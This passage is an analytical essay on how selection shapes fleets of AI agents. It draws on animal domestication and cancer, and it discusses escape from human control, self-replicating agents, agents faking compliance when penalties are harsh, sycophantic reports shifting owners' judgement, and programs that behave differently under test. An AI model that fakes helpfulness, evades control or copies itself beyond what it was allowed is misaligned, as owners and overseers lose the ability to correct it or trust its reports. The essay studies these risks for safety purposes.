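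This is almost the same distinction as the one between domesticated and feral AI, but the three are much less confident that the breeder scenario will last. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals' reproduction, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which may affect whether people can control AI's reproduction. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that they recommend centralised and complete control over AI reproduction, because imperfect control favours whatever can escape it.

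Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. The example shows that a program can become stronger without developing a drive to dominate. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software, rents servers and pays bills has the skills that copying requires.

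An obedient agent would not use those skills to escape, but greater intelligence could still weaken its owner's control by making its work harder to judge. Suppose Adler's agents design a successor configuration and recommend it for reasons too complicated for Adler to follow. Adler can refuse, but would have no good grounds for doing so, and a competitor who accepted such a recommendation might do better.

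The contrast with animals needs qualifying, because people did breed dogs for obedience, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself notes that breeding made domestic species more controllable. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's claim is easier to defend if it concerns only reproduction, since thicker wool does not help a ram get through a fence to mate. Even then, selection for one trait can change others that the breeder never considered.

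### Siberian foxes and terse calculators

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment on domestication in 1959. He took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred them in Siberia, choosing the parents of each generation only for their tameness. The researchers typically let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. The tamest cubs, which they called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work, reported in 1999 that the elite had grown from 18 per cent of cubs in the tenth generation to 35 per cent in the twentieth, and to between 70 and 80 per cent after more than thirty generations.

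The foxes also changed in appearance. About 12.4 per cent of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary farm foxes, and tightly curled tails were about eleven times as common. Many biologists took this as evidence that selection for tameness alone produces the patches, curls and floppy ears of domestic animals. Floppy ears, which feature in most popular accounts, were rare in both groups, at 0.23 per cent of tame foxes and 0.17 per cent of farm foxes.

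In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this interpretation. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from the 1920s already show spotted and friendly ones. Some of the traits therefore existed before the experiment, and in a small closed population they could have become common through chance and inbreeding. The change in behaviour is well established, but with a single tame population it is hard to tell how much of the change in appearance came from selecting for tameness.

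Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating their runs and including populations without selection, which let them trace the collapse of accuracy in their token market to its cause. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the populations without selection, so it came from how the model does arithmetic. An owner who picked agents that used one standard deviation fewer tokens than average could expect them to be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate.

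An owner who selects AI agents only for cheap answers, and ends up with agents that also give wrong ones, has practised what Darwin called unconscious selection. In arithmetic, anyone can check the answers and stop accuracy from collapsing. Other side effects of selection are harder to guess. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in many unrelated ways.

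### Many breeders and imperfect tests

The two sides continued their exchange through the middle of 2026, and one dispute was whether AI still has breeders when thousands of people can copy and modify it. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that the way many users, hobbyists and competitors shape open models looks less like husbandry and more like ecology. Boudry answers that domestication never had a central plan either. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without thinking about it, and their different tastes produced many breeds. Such varied tastes should also make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

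That is a good answer when breeders want different things. Shepherds wanted dogs that herd and hunters wanted dogs that fetch, so dogs diverged. Companies also use AI agents for different tasks, but nearly all of them want lower bills. If ten thousand companies independently drop their more expensive agents, they shift the whole population toward cheaper ones, much as a single breeder would, although no company intends this or can stop it alone.

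A related dispute concerns what happens after a developer releases a model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that even if developers select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and attackers for offensive power, which could bring back selfish traits. Boudry compares this with tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. The harm came from the companies' desire for profit, not from blind evolution.

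Domestication is a fair comparison, but it doesn't show that owners remain in charge. Tobacco companies make cigarettes to suit their own wishes, and the cigarettes partly create the smoker's desire for them. Similarly, if a platform selects agents that keep their owners subscribed, each agent can follow every instruction and still have traits that suit the platform better than the owner.

The two sides also disagreed about testing. In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a trading agent makes one disastrous trade in a million, a developer who checks 10,000 trades has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate, if Adler's five thousand agents each make 100 trades a day, together they will make a disastrous trade every two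 days on average.

Boudry responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. They judged animals by how they looked and behaved, and this was good enough. It sometimes went wrong, as with the potato varieties Boudry and Friederich mention, which turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. But a breeder could usually discover a bad potato or a vicious puppy before it had many descendants, whereas exact copying puts the same fault into thousands of agents on the day they start.

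Harsher punishment does not make up for poor tests. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties for self-directed behaviour favour genuine compliance only within a certain range. Weak penalties don't deter the behaviour, and very strong ones make it more rewarding to fake compliance or evade control. Selection can also mislead an owner when no agent hides anything, as with the terse calculators.

The largest remaining disagreement is about timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite themselves, brings AI closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that the agents produce successors according to their scores on programming tests that people chose. In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting in tests. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which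 a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible damage is severe.

Boudry considers the principle a poor guide because it ignores the benefits that people give up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects some to escape eventually and predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe. Feral AI might also keep some of its bred character, as feral dogs do. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, the helpfulness bred into AI gradually disappears after control ends, unless people continue to reward it.

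For obedient fleets, the test proposed by Rana and Singh is more useful than a forecast of escape. They would check whether a system has five properties:

- it can start new copies by itself;
- changes to its prompts, memory or tools persist in later copies;
- it has some way of producing variants;
- rewards or market results favour some variants over others;
- it can act on the outside world, for example by renting servers.

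Adler's fleet has all five once its agents write notes that new agents load, even though no agent ever disobeys. Rana and Singh also propose firm limits. One would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own, which would stop both Adler's and Brandt's fleets from growing without a human decision.

### When the keeper changes too

Human control of reproduction would matter less if the things people breed changed what people want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised this possibility by asking who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry dismisses the question, likening it to the claim that a poodle's genes manipulate people. The answer may differ from crop to crop.

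Wheat is the best-known case. The ears of wild wheat break apart when ripe and scatter their seeds. Early farmers gathered more grain from plants whose ears stayed whole, and sowed some of it, so these plants became common without anyone planning it. Domestic wheat now depends on people to spread its seed. The people who grew it changed too. *Domestication and Agriculture are the Outcome of Plant Gene-Human Culture Coevolution* attributes new political institutions and forms of social organisation to farming, and *Sugar rush*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes how farming peoples adapted genetically to starchy food.

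The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the idea that wheat domesticated humans. By the usual test it did not, because wheat does not control which people have children. But growing wheat did limit people's choices, whether or not it changed their preferences. Farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering could, so their descendants could not go back to the old way of life, even if they would have preferred it.

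An owner can become dependent on obedient agents in the same way. If Brandt dismisses the human traders and the agents then take on a hundred times as much business, Brandt can still replace one configuration with another but can no longer do without agents, even though Brandt's tastes may not have changed.

There is little sign that sugar beet changed what its breeders wanted. Breeders raised the sugar content of the root from about 6 per cent around 1800 to about 18 per cent today because factories wanted more sugar from each tonne. People had liked sweet food long before that, and nobody eating a cake can tell how sugary the beets were. A better beet could affect people's tastes only indirectly, by making sugar cheaper. Similarly, an agent that does its accounts with fewer tokens spreads because its owner already wanted lower costs.

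Cannabis is different because it affects the people who choose it. The average THC content of samples seized in the United States rose from about 4 per cent in 1995 to about 12 per cent in 2014. Regular users develop tolerance and need more THC for the same effect, so strong cannabis can create demand for stronger cannabis. Growers had other reasons to increase its strength, including that smaller packages are easier to smuggle, and the figures don't show how much tolerance contributed. To the extent that it did, earlier selection helped shape the preference that guided later selection.

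Agents that advise their owners could have such an effect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and sycophantic instead of domineering. It warns that talking to such AI may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make those people more extreme. An obedient agent could do this to its owner without lying or having any aim of its own. For example, it might put the day's profits at the top of its report and the risks at the bottom because owners kept the agents that wrote reports this way.

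Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, Brandt's appetite for risk is 20 and Adler's is 80. Both use the same agent, whose reports make a level of 90 seem normal, and each month both owners move 5 per cent of the remaining way towards 90. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 60 × 0.95^12, or about 32, after a year and to less than 3 after five years. By then the two owners would approve nearly the same successors for their agents. Swapping the owners would barely change which configurations spread, so the result would be close to strong displacement even though a human had approved every copy.

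The rate of 5 per cent is invented, and the conclusion holds only if nothing else influences the owners. If family and colleagues pull each owner back towards their original view as strongly as the agent pulls them towards 90, each settles halfway between the two, Brandt at 55 and Adler at 85, and half of the original difference lasts indefinitely. Owners who want to know whether an agent has changed their judgement could write down what they want before they start using it, or ask someone who has never used it to choose between the same two successors.

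## Whether owner approval still decides when AI picks the agents to copy

Adler and Brandt may differ in their appetite for risk for years, but this affects the population of agents only if it changes which agents multiply. An owner's approval is a *binding filter* if different agents would have multiplied had the owner wanted something different. We can't tell whether approval is binding from a record of approvals and refusals alone. Suppose Adler accepts every successor that an AI system proposes. If the system has learned to propose only what Adler likes, Adler's preferences decide which agents multiply even though Adler never refuses one. Brandt may refuse nine proposals out of ten and have much less influence. If all ten proposed agents reinvest everything, Brandt decides which of them spreads, but the instruction to reinvest spreads whichever one Brandt picks. Approval can therefore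 be binding for one trait and not for another.

### Ten candidates out of a thousand

An owner can influence copying in four ways: by setting the *criterion* for a good candidate, drawing up the *shortlist*, giving or refusing final *consent*, and *reversing* a choice later, such as by restoring an earlier version. A home dog breeder usually does all of this alone. Owners of AI agents can delegate any part of it, and most would have to delegate the shortlist, because nobody has time to examine a thousand configurations.

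Suppose an AI system narrows 1,000 candidates to ten and Adler makes the final selection. Information theorists measure such choices in bits. Each halving of the field counts as one bit, so narrowing *N* candidates to *n* takes log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. The system contributes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If Adler approves nine of the ten, that adds log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, about 2 per cent of the total. If Adler picks a single candidate, that adds 3.3 bits, a third of the total.

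A small share may still be enough for the owner to decide which agents spread, because bits measure how much a step narrows the field, not whose preferences it follows. If Adler has told the system to rank candidates by their losses in a simulated crash, the 6.6 bits come from applying Adler's own criterion. If Adler had asked for the highest profit, the shortlist would have been different. Adler could approve all ten unread, adding no bits, and would still have decided which agents spread. Similarly, an employer who tells an agency to send only qualified welders has made the most important decision before meeting anyone.

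If the system uses some other criterion, it may exclude the agents an owner wants before the owner chooses. Suppose Brandt wants an agent that keeps a cash reserve, and 50 of the 1,000 candidates do. If the ranking has nothing to do with reserves, the chance that at least one of the 50 reaches the shortlist is about 40 per cent. If the system ranks by last quarter's profit, which a reserve tends to reduce, the chance is lower. If none of them does, Brandt may study the ten for a week and contribute the full 3.3 bits, but still can't choose a cautious agent. Asking for another list would help, but Brandt would first have to suspect that this one was missing something.

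### Agents that choose which agents to copy

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-rewriting coding agents that Boudry and his critics argued about, people set the criterion and software does the rest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one agent, built on a language model whose weights never changed, and ran the system for 80 rounds. In each round, a program drew a parent from an archive of earlier agents, with better odds for agents that had higher scores on programming tests and fewer working offspring. The parent used the logs of its own test runs to propose an improvement, then edited its own code to make it. The offspring joined the archive if it could still edit code. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

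The agents could not change the rule for selecting which agents to copy, and no person had to approve a copy. Boudry's view is that people still decide which agents reproduce because people chose the tests, and one of the experiments comes close to checking this. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with only Python programming tasks. Its agents did slightly better at Python, and worse at other languages, than agents from the version with all languages. The tests people chose therefore still influenced which agents were produced, even though nobody approved individual copies.

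Agents can also take over the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the system to other tasks, including reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training a robot. In one experiment, the system began by choosing parents at random, but the newest agent could rewrite the procedure. In every run, agents soon replaced random choice with a formula that balanced picking high scorers against trying neglected candidates. The initial agent scored 0.030 on average. The best agents scored 0.428 when parent choice stayed random, 0.491 when agents could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 under a rule that people had designed. With only five runs of each method, the differences between the three are not statistically significant.

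Most of the improvement happened even when parents were chosen at random, because agents learned from test results when they redesigned themselves. Whoever chooses the tests may therefore have more influence than whoever chooses the parents. People controlled the tests throughout. For paper reviewing, agents were scored on how well they matched past human decisions to accept or reject papers, so the reviewers behind those decisions unknowingly helped determine which agents counted as best.

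*Organon* (2026) describes a system for scientific discovery in which, in most runs, an AI agent chose the parents in place of the original rule. The recorded scores were so close that the original rule hardly favoured the better candidates. In one task, where six workers started before any had reported a result, a sharper rule that favoured the best candidate without offspring sent five of seven attempts to the same parent, and none of the five improved on it.

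High scores can also mislead whoever gives final approval. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested four pools of four strong agents each, using the same process to generate offspring from every agent. In every pool, the highest-scoring agent was not the one whose offspring improved most. An owner who always approves the best performer may therefore be choosing a poor ancestor, and so may an AI selector that relies on the same scores.

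### Selectors with tastes of their own

An AI system can apply an owner's criterion badly without disobeying. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour an item when a model has written its description. They used human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries, and five models each wrote their own version of every one. The same models then chose between the human version and a model's version, seeing each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published data. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges did so 36 per cent of the time.

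Repeated selection would magnify such a preference. Suppose all the agents in a population are equally good at their jobs, but half have human-written descriptions and half have AI-written ones, and each kind is copied in proportion to how often a selector chooses it. If the selector chooses AI-written text 77 per cent of the time, the ratio of agents with AI-written descriptions to those with human-written ones grows by a factor of 77/23 each round. After three rounds, 97 per cent of the agents have AI-written descriptions. With the human judges as selectors, the share would be 15 per cent.

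Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models never learned who had written what, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. Żatuchin's analysis gives this objection some support. If models recognised and favoured their own writing, each should have chosen its own descriptions unusually often. Across the three kinds of item, a model's own text had an advantage of only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but could easily have missed one of three.

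A taste that all models share is harder for owners to correct than a tendency of each model to favour its own prose. If each model favoured its own prose, Adler and Brandt could choose selectors from different companies, and the biases would point in different directions. A shared taste pushes both fleets the same way whatever the owners prefer. Models also chose by position. In the runs that recorded this, they typically decided about 40 per cent of items by choosing whichever description came first, or whichever came second, regardless of content. Showing every pair in both orders cancels out this bias, but an owner who runs the comparison only once is still exposed to it.

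The models in the experiment are now old, and they judged descriptions instead of performance. If someone selects trading agents by their audited returns, a preference for certain prose will have little effect on the choice. The risk is greater where quality is hard to measure, as in research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

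In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs of proposals, give or take about ten points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 per cent. Two other leading models scored near chance. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69 per cent when the two proposals addressed different research questions. When both addressed the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

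These percentages show how much of a selector's work reflects the owner's criterion. Choosing one of two candidates is one bit of selection. If a selector makes the right choice with probability *q*, and errs equally often in both directions, its choice carries 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits about what the owner wants. That is 0.03 bits at 60 per cent and 0.22 at 77 per cent. The rest of the bit comes from chance or the selector's own preferences. By this measure, a system could do most of the selection in a fleet while very little of that selection reflected what the owner wants.

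Owners may also lack a settled criterion for the system to apply. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent, barely better than chance. It rose to 68 per cent after they talked and excluded judgements they felt unsure about.

AI can also narrow the field before anyone draws up a shortlist, if it writes the candidates. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the researchers' choices, though they were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than the concrete approaches they took. An owner who knows only the general direction of each candidate might not notice the mismatch in approaches.

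### Supporting the AI that helped

People can also influence copying by supporting systems that have served them well. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, people preferentially restore helpful instances after a failure, which makes serving people a kind of insurance. A helpful instance gives up a fraction *c* of its growth in a normal AI generation, but benefits when a shared failure, which has probability *p*, strikes the whole lineage. A lineage that mixes helpful and self-directed behaviour can then outgrow one that never helps.

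The insurance is worthless if people can't tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. Let *s* be the probability that people restore a helpful instance and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-directed one. If the AI cannot restore itself and people give no rewards between failures, selection favours a helpful share of

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative, and at most one. The first term is the value of the insurance, and the second subtracts for the restoration that self-directed instances get without paying for it. Suppose failures strike in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of growth. With perfect judgement, selection favours helpful behaviour 20 per cent of the time. At an accuracy of 95 per cent the share falls to 15 per cent, at 90 per cent to 8 per cent, and at about 85 per cent to nothing. If the AI can restore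 itself even a fifth as well as people can, no accuracy is high enough.

The scores on research proposals give a rough sense of how demanding this is. If people always restored one of two instances, one helpful and one self-directed, *s* would be the proportion of times they chose the helpful one. With the same 10 per cent disadvantage for helpful instances and an accuracy of 77 per cent, some helpfulness survives only if shared failures occur in more than about 4 per cent of generations. At 60 per cent accuracy, they must occur in more than one generation in six. Recognising a helpful system may be much easier than recognising a good research proposal.

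Rewards between failures can have a stronger effect on selection. If people give extra resources, equal to a fraction *B* of normal growth, to the systems they judge helpful, selection favours complete helpfulness once (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. If helpfulness reduces growth by 10 per cent, the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent of normal growth when people judge with 90 per cent accuracy, and 50 per cent when they judge with 60 per cent accuracy. Paying customers already provide such rewards, so selection may favour agents that serve someone, though not necessarily their owner.

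Judging also takes time and money. Lo and Zhao compare people who judge AI systems carefully with people who support them indiscriminately. In the example with 2 per cent failures, more than about 71 per cent of people would have to judge, without ever making a mistake, before selection favoured any helpfulness. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who skip the work of judging do better, and careful judging disappears. If those who judge keep enough of the benefit, judging can spread, but only once enough others already do it. This problem is probably smaller inside a single fleet, because Brandt gets most of the benefit from checking Brandt's own agents. It is larger for faults that harm the whole market, because each owner would prefer that someone else find them.

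Punishment works less well when people misjudge instances. In another part of the model, people cut the number of copies an instance leaves if they judge it self-directed, and they misjudge 10 per cent of instances. Before any punishment, genuine helpfulness again reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent. An instance can instead merely appear helpful, which reduces its growth by 15 per cent, or escape control, which reduces it by 20 per cent. The table gives each type's growth relative to an unpunished, self-directed instance.

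| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely helpful | Appears helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful instances grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that, they lose more from mistaken punishment than they gain by not having to keep up appearances. Escaping would be disobedient, but an agent can merely appear helpful without intending to deceive, just as some simple self-copying programs have behaved differently under test. Judging agents more accurately solves the problem more reliably than reducing the penalty. If the error rate in the example fell from 10 to 5 per cent, genuinely helpful instances would grow fastest at every penalty above about 11 per cent.

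### Keeping the title and losing the power

An owner who delegates the choice of agents still owns the agents, the computers and the profits. The owner can see the results and, since the agents are obedient, can order them to do something else at any time. Shareholders can be comfortable in a similar position. Many know little about how their companies work and have never opposed a manager's plan, yet they receive their dividends. Profit is easy to define and measure, and courts protect the shareholders' claim to it. Owners of obedient agents should do even better, because these agents, unlike managers, have no interests of their own.

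Critics reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The country's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. In the terms used here, royal assent is a filter that does not bind, because a monarch with very different opinions would sign the same laws.

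The ceremony of royal assent fits obedient agents better than the history behind it does. English kings lost their power to people who resisted them, not by signing papers they hadn't read. Charles I fought a war against Parliament, lost, and was executed in 1649, and an invasion drove out James II in 1688. A monarch who refused assent today would face ministers, judges and voters with aims of their own. But if Brandt refuses a successor, Brandt's agents carry on with the old configuration. Obedient agents can't take power from an owner by resisting, so an owner would have to lose it in some other way.

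An owner may see the results but be unable to tell that anything is wrong. Suppose a new configuration earns one percentage point a year less than the old one would have, while the yearly gap between the two fluctuates by about ten points. The average gap exceeds twice its standard error only after (2 × 10/1)², or 400, years. Running both versions side by side in the same markets might reduce the fluctuation to two points, which would shorten the wait to 16 years. Owners can quickly catch a configuration that loses half their money, but they could fail to detect a small, persistent loss in their lifetimes.

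An owner may also see the problem but find that every remedy would do more harm. If rivals use the same kind of agent, going back to a slower one could hurt the owner more than the fault does. In a company or a state, other people also have a say besides the person in charge. If a new chief executive orders the agents to follow a less profitable strategy, the board and the lenders may object, and the order may break the company's own rules. If the agents obey the company, they may have to refuse the chief executive. The comparison with kings is much closer here, because other people and institutions can insist on the existing arrangement.

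Shareholders are also weaker evidence for the owners' side than they seem. When one shareholder sells to another, the dividends go to someone else but the company's strategy usually stays the same. Owners of AI agents can likewise keep all the money while the differences between them stop affecting which configurations spread. This doesn't hurt an owner who only wants a good return, but an owner who wants the fleet to stay out of gambling or weapons needs the power to change what it does, which legal ownership alone may not provide.

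Owners of obedient agents can test their own power more easily than a king can. Brandt could give the selecting system two opposite briefs, one asking for caution and one for risk, and compare the shortlists. If the same ten candidates appear both times, Brandt's criterion isn't affecting the selection. Adding a few random candidates to the shortlist without marking them could show Brandt what the system tends to leave out. To test whether a choice is still reversible, Brandt could run the fleet on last year's configuration for a week.

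## Cancer as a model of selection among one owner's agents

An owner who chooses which configuration goes into a fleet may still not control how it changes there. If Adler's agents save notes, edit their own prompts and start subagents, copies that began identical will diverge, and some versions will spread faster than others. Similarly, the cells in every human body descend from one fertilised egg, but they mutate as they divide, and some mutants outgrow their neighbours. Biologists call this *somatic evolution*, and cancer is its best-known result.

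### Evolution inside one body

*The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (Nowell, 1976) describes how a tumour evolves. It usually starts when a change in one normal cell lets it multiply faster than the cells around it. Its descendants are genetically unstable, so new variants keep appearing. Nearly all of these die, because their metabolism works badly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally one multiplies faster than the rest of the tumour, and its descendants dominate the tumour until an even faster variant appears. The cells meet Lewontin's three conditions: they differ, some multiply faster than others, and they pass their changes on when they divide. As a tumour progresses, its cells tend to lose the machinery for their specialised work and get better at dividing and invading.

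Selection among cells also happens in people who have no tumour. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) examined 844 small samples of oesophagus lining from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. None of the donors had a known disease of the oesophagus, and the tissue looked normal under the microscope. Cells had an average of at least several hundred mutations in donors in their twenties and over 2,000 late in life. Cells with mutations in the gene NOTCH1 made up 1 to 6 per cent of the lining in the three donors under 40, and roughly 30 to 80 per cent in five of the six older donors.

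To test whether these clones had grown by chance, Martincorena and colleagues compared mutations that alter a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. If chance alone decided which clones grew, clones carrying either kind would reach a detectable size equally often, after allowing for how often each kind arises. Across the 74 genes studied, clones carrying mutations that cut a protein short reached that size 8.6 times as often as expected, so selection accounts for about 88 per cent of those detected (1 − 1/8.6). Fourteen genes showed clear signs of selection, and at least eleven of those are known to drive oesophageal cancer.

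A clone that spreads does not necessarily harm the body. NOTCH1 mutations occur in only about 10 per cent of the cancers that arise from the normal lining of the oesophagus, so they are rarer in these cancers than in the healthy tissue of most older donors. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, found that these mutations help clones spread but impair tumour growth. Mutations in another gene, TP53, are much less common in healthy tissue but occur in over 90 per cent of the cancers. Both kinds of clone spread because their cells outcompete neighbouring cells, whether that harms or protects the person.

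### How bodies keep their cells in check

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) treats cancer as cheating in a cooperative system. Healthy cells limit how much they divide, die when the body no longer needs them, do specialised work, share oxygen and food, and maintain the tissue around them. In cancer, all five forms of cooperation break down. *Cheating* here means breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater a reproductive advantage. It requires neither a plan nor an evolved strategy, so a cell can cheat because of a copying error.

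Bodies have several defences. In most animals, eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells, the *germline*, so a mutant clone can cover most of a person's oesophagus without being passed on to their children. Each child also starts from a single cell, as *Cancer risk across mammals* notes of complex organisms in general. The child's cells therefore have almost no genetic differences at first, and selection among them has little effect until mutations build up again.

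Other defences act during life. Most human cells can divide only a limited number of times, because the protective caps on their chromosomes get shorter with each division. Cells that start multiplying when they shouldn't can also trigger their own death or stop dividing permanently. The immune system destroys many of the rest, though Aktipis and colleagues point out that tumours often benefit from the resulting inflammation.

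These defences have improved as animals have become larger. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto observed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. If every cell carried the same risk each year, a human would be about 30,000 times as likely as a mouse to get cancer, but this is not the case. Biologists call this mismatch *Peto's paradox*.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto never denied this, and that the puzzle is why the increase is so much smaller than expected from the number of cells. The two sides disagree mainly about what the paradox is. Butler and colleagues themselves estimate that the Asian elephant gets about as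 much cancer as expected in an animal a tenth its size, such as a tiger.

Elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, which make their damaged cells die more readily (*Conserved Pathways, Divergent Outcomes*). Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, maintain their DNA unusually well (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026, *Insights into a long life without cancer*). *From mice to humans* describes a comparison of 16 mammals, which found that long-lived species gain far fewer mutations a year than short-lived ones but end their lives with a similar total.

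Within a species, however, larger individuals do get more cancer. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that large dogs die of it more often than small ones, and that tall people get it more often than short people. A Great Dane has many more cells than a terrier, but people bred it for size in far less time than elephants had to evolve their defences against it.

### A rule that spreads inside a fleet

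Adler's fleet could undergo somatic evolution without any agent disobeying. It might have room for 5,000 trading agents and a scheduling program that reassigns the places every night in proportion to how many jobs each version finished. Most agents start one subagent for each job, but one version has saved a note that it is quicker to start four and use the first good answer. Adler never said how many subagents a job may have, so both versions obey.

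The version with four subagents finishes 10 per cent more jobs, so the ratio of its places to the others' is multiplied by 1.1 each night. If it starts with 50 places, or 1 per cent of the total, it holds half of the places after seven weeks and 99 per cent after fourteen. But suppose an ordinary agent brings in $100 a day and spends $40 on computing, while an agent with four subagents brings in $110 and spends $80. By the time the version with subagents has taken over, the fleet's daily profit has fallen from about $300,000 to about $150,000.

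A version's rule for spending its budget can spread in the same way. If the scheduler gives more computing power to versions that used up last month's allowance, a version that uses its allowance to check every trade five times will get more than one that checks twice and saves the rest. Parasites among self-copying programs also gain at the expense of others, but they can do so without an owner to give them instructions.

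The version with four subagents isn't cheating by Aktipis and colleagues' definition, because it breaks no rule. It is more like the clones in a healthy oesophagus than a tumour. It spreads while every agent appears to be doing its job, and whether it does harm depends on costs the scheduler doesn't count. The same rule might raise profits in another fleet where computing is cheap.

Competition between fleets can work against such a rule. If Brandt's scheduler counts profit instead of finished jobs, the rule disappears from Brandt's fleet within days, and Brandt's agents continue to earn twice as much each as Adler's. In Lewontin's mould, too, selection inside the cells favoured what selection among whole organisms opposed. The example therefore supports only weak displacement. Versions of the agent have become units of selection, but the fleets also differ in success because their owners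 chose different schedulers.

Adler could copy each of the body's defences, though all of them have weak points.

| Defence in a body | Counterpart in a fleet | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate germline | New agents come only from a protected master file | Adler updates the file with notes from the most successful agents |
| Single-cell start | Every project begins with copies of one agent | The copies load an old memory file as soon as they start |
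| Limits on division | A cap on subagents, including those that subagents start | Versions that use more computing power per subagent spread instead |
| Cell death | Subagents stop and lose their notes when a job ends | Another agent has already saved the notes |
| Immune policing | Separate agents check costs and results | They run on the same model and overlook the same faults |

Limits work better on obedient agents than on cells, because a mutation can disable a cell's limit on division, while an obedient agent by definition follows an explicit cap. But a cap restricts only the behaviour it covers. If Adler allows one subagent per job, selection can still favour any other costly habit that finishes more jobs, and Adler has to notice each one before forbidding it.

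Growth makes this harder, for the reason Peto gave. If Adler's 5,000 agents each start 20 subagents a day, and one start in ten million produces a harmful variant that gets past the existing checks, the fleet will produce one such variant about every 100 days. Ten years later, when the fleet is about a thousand times as large, it will produce ten a day. Adding a check that misses only one variant in a thousand would bring the rate back to one every 100 days, provided that it doesn't miss the same variants as the other checks. Without added checks, a growing fleet is more like a large dog, which has a higher risk of cancer than a small one, than like an elephant, which has extra defences against cancer.

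### Starting again from a clean copy

Adler can delete every running agent and start 5,000 new ones from a master copy, using a checksum to confirm that the file is the original. Nobody can do the same for a worn oesophagus by replacing it with fresh tissue grown from the egg the person came from. If Adler resets the agents every 30 days, a rule that begins in one agent and spreads to 10 per cent more agents each day reaches only about 17 of the 5,000 before the reset removes it, even if Adler doesn't know the rule exists.

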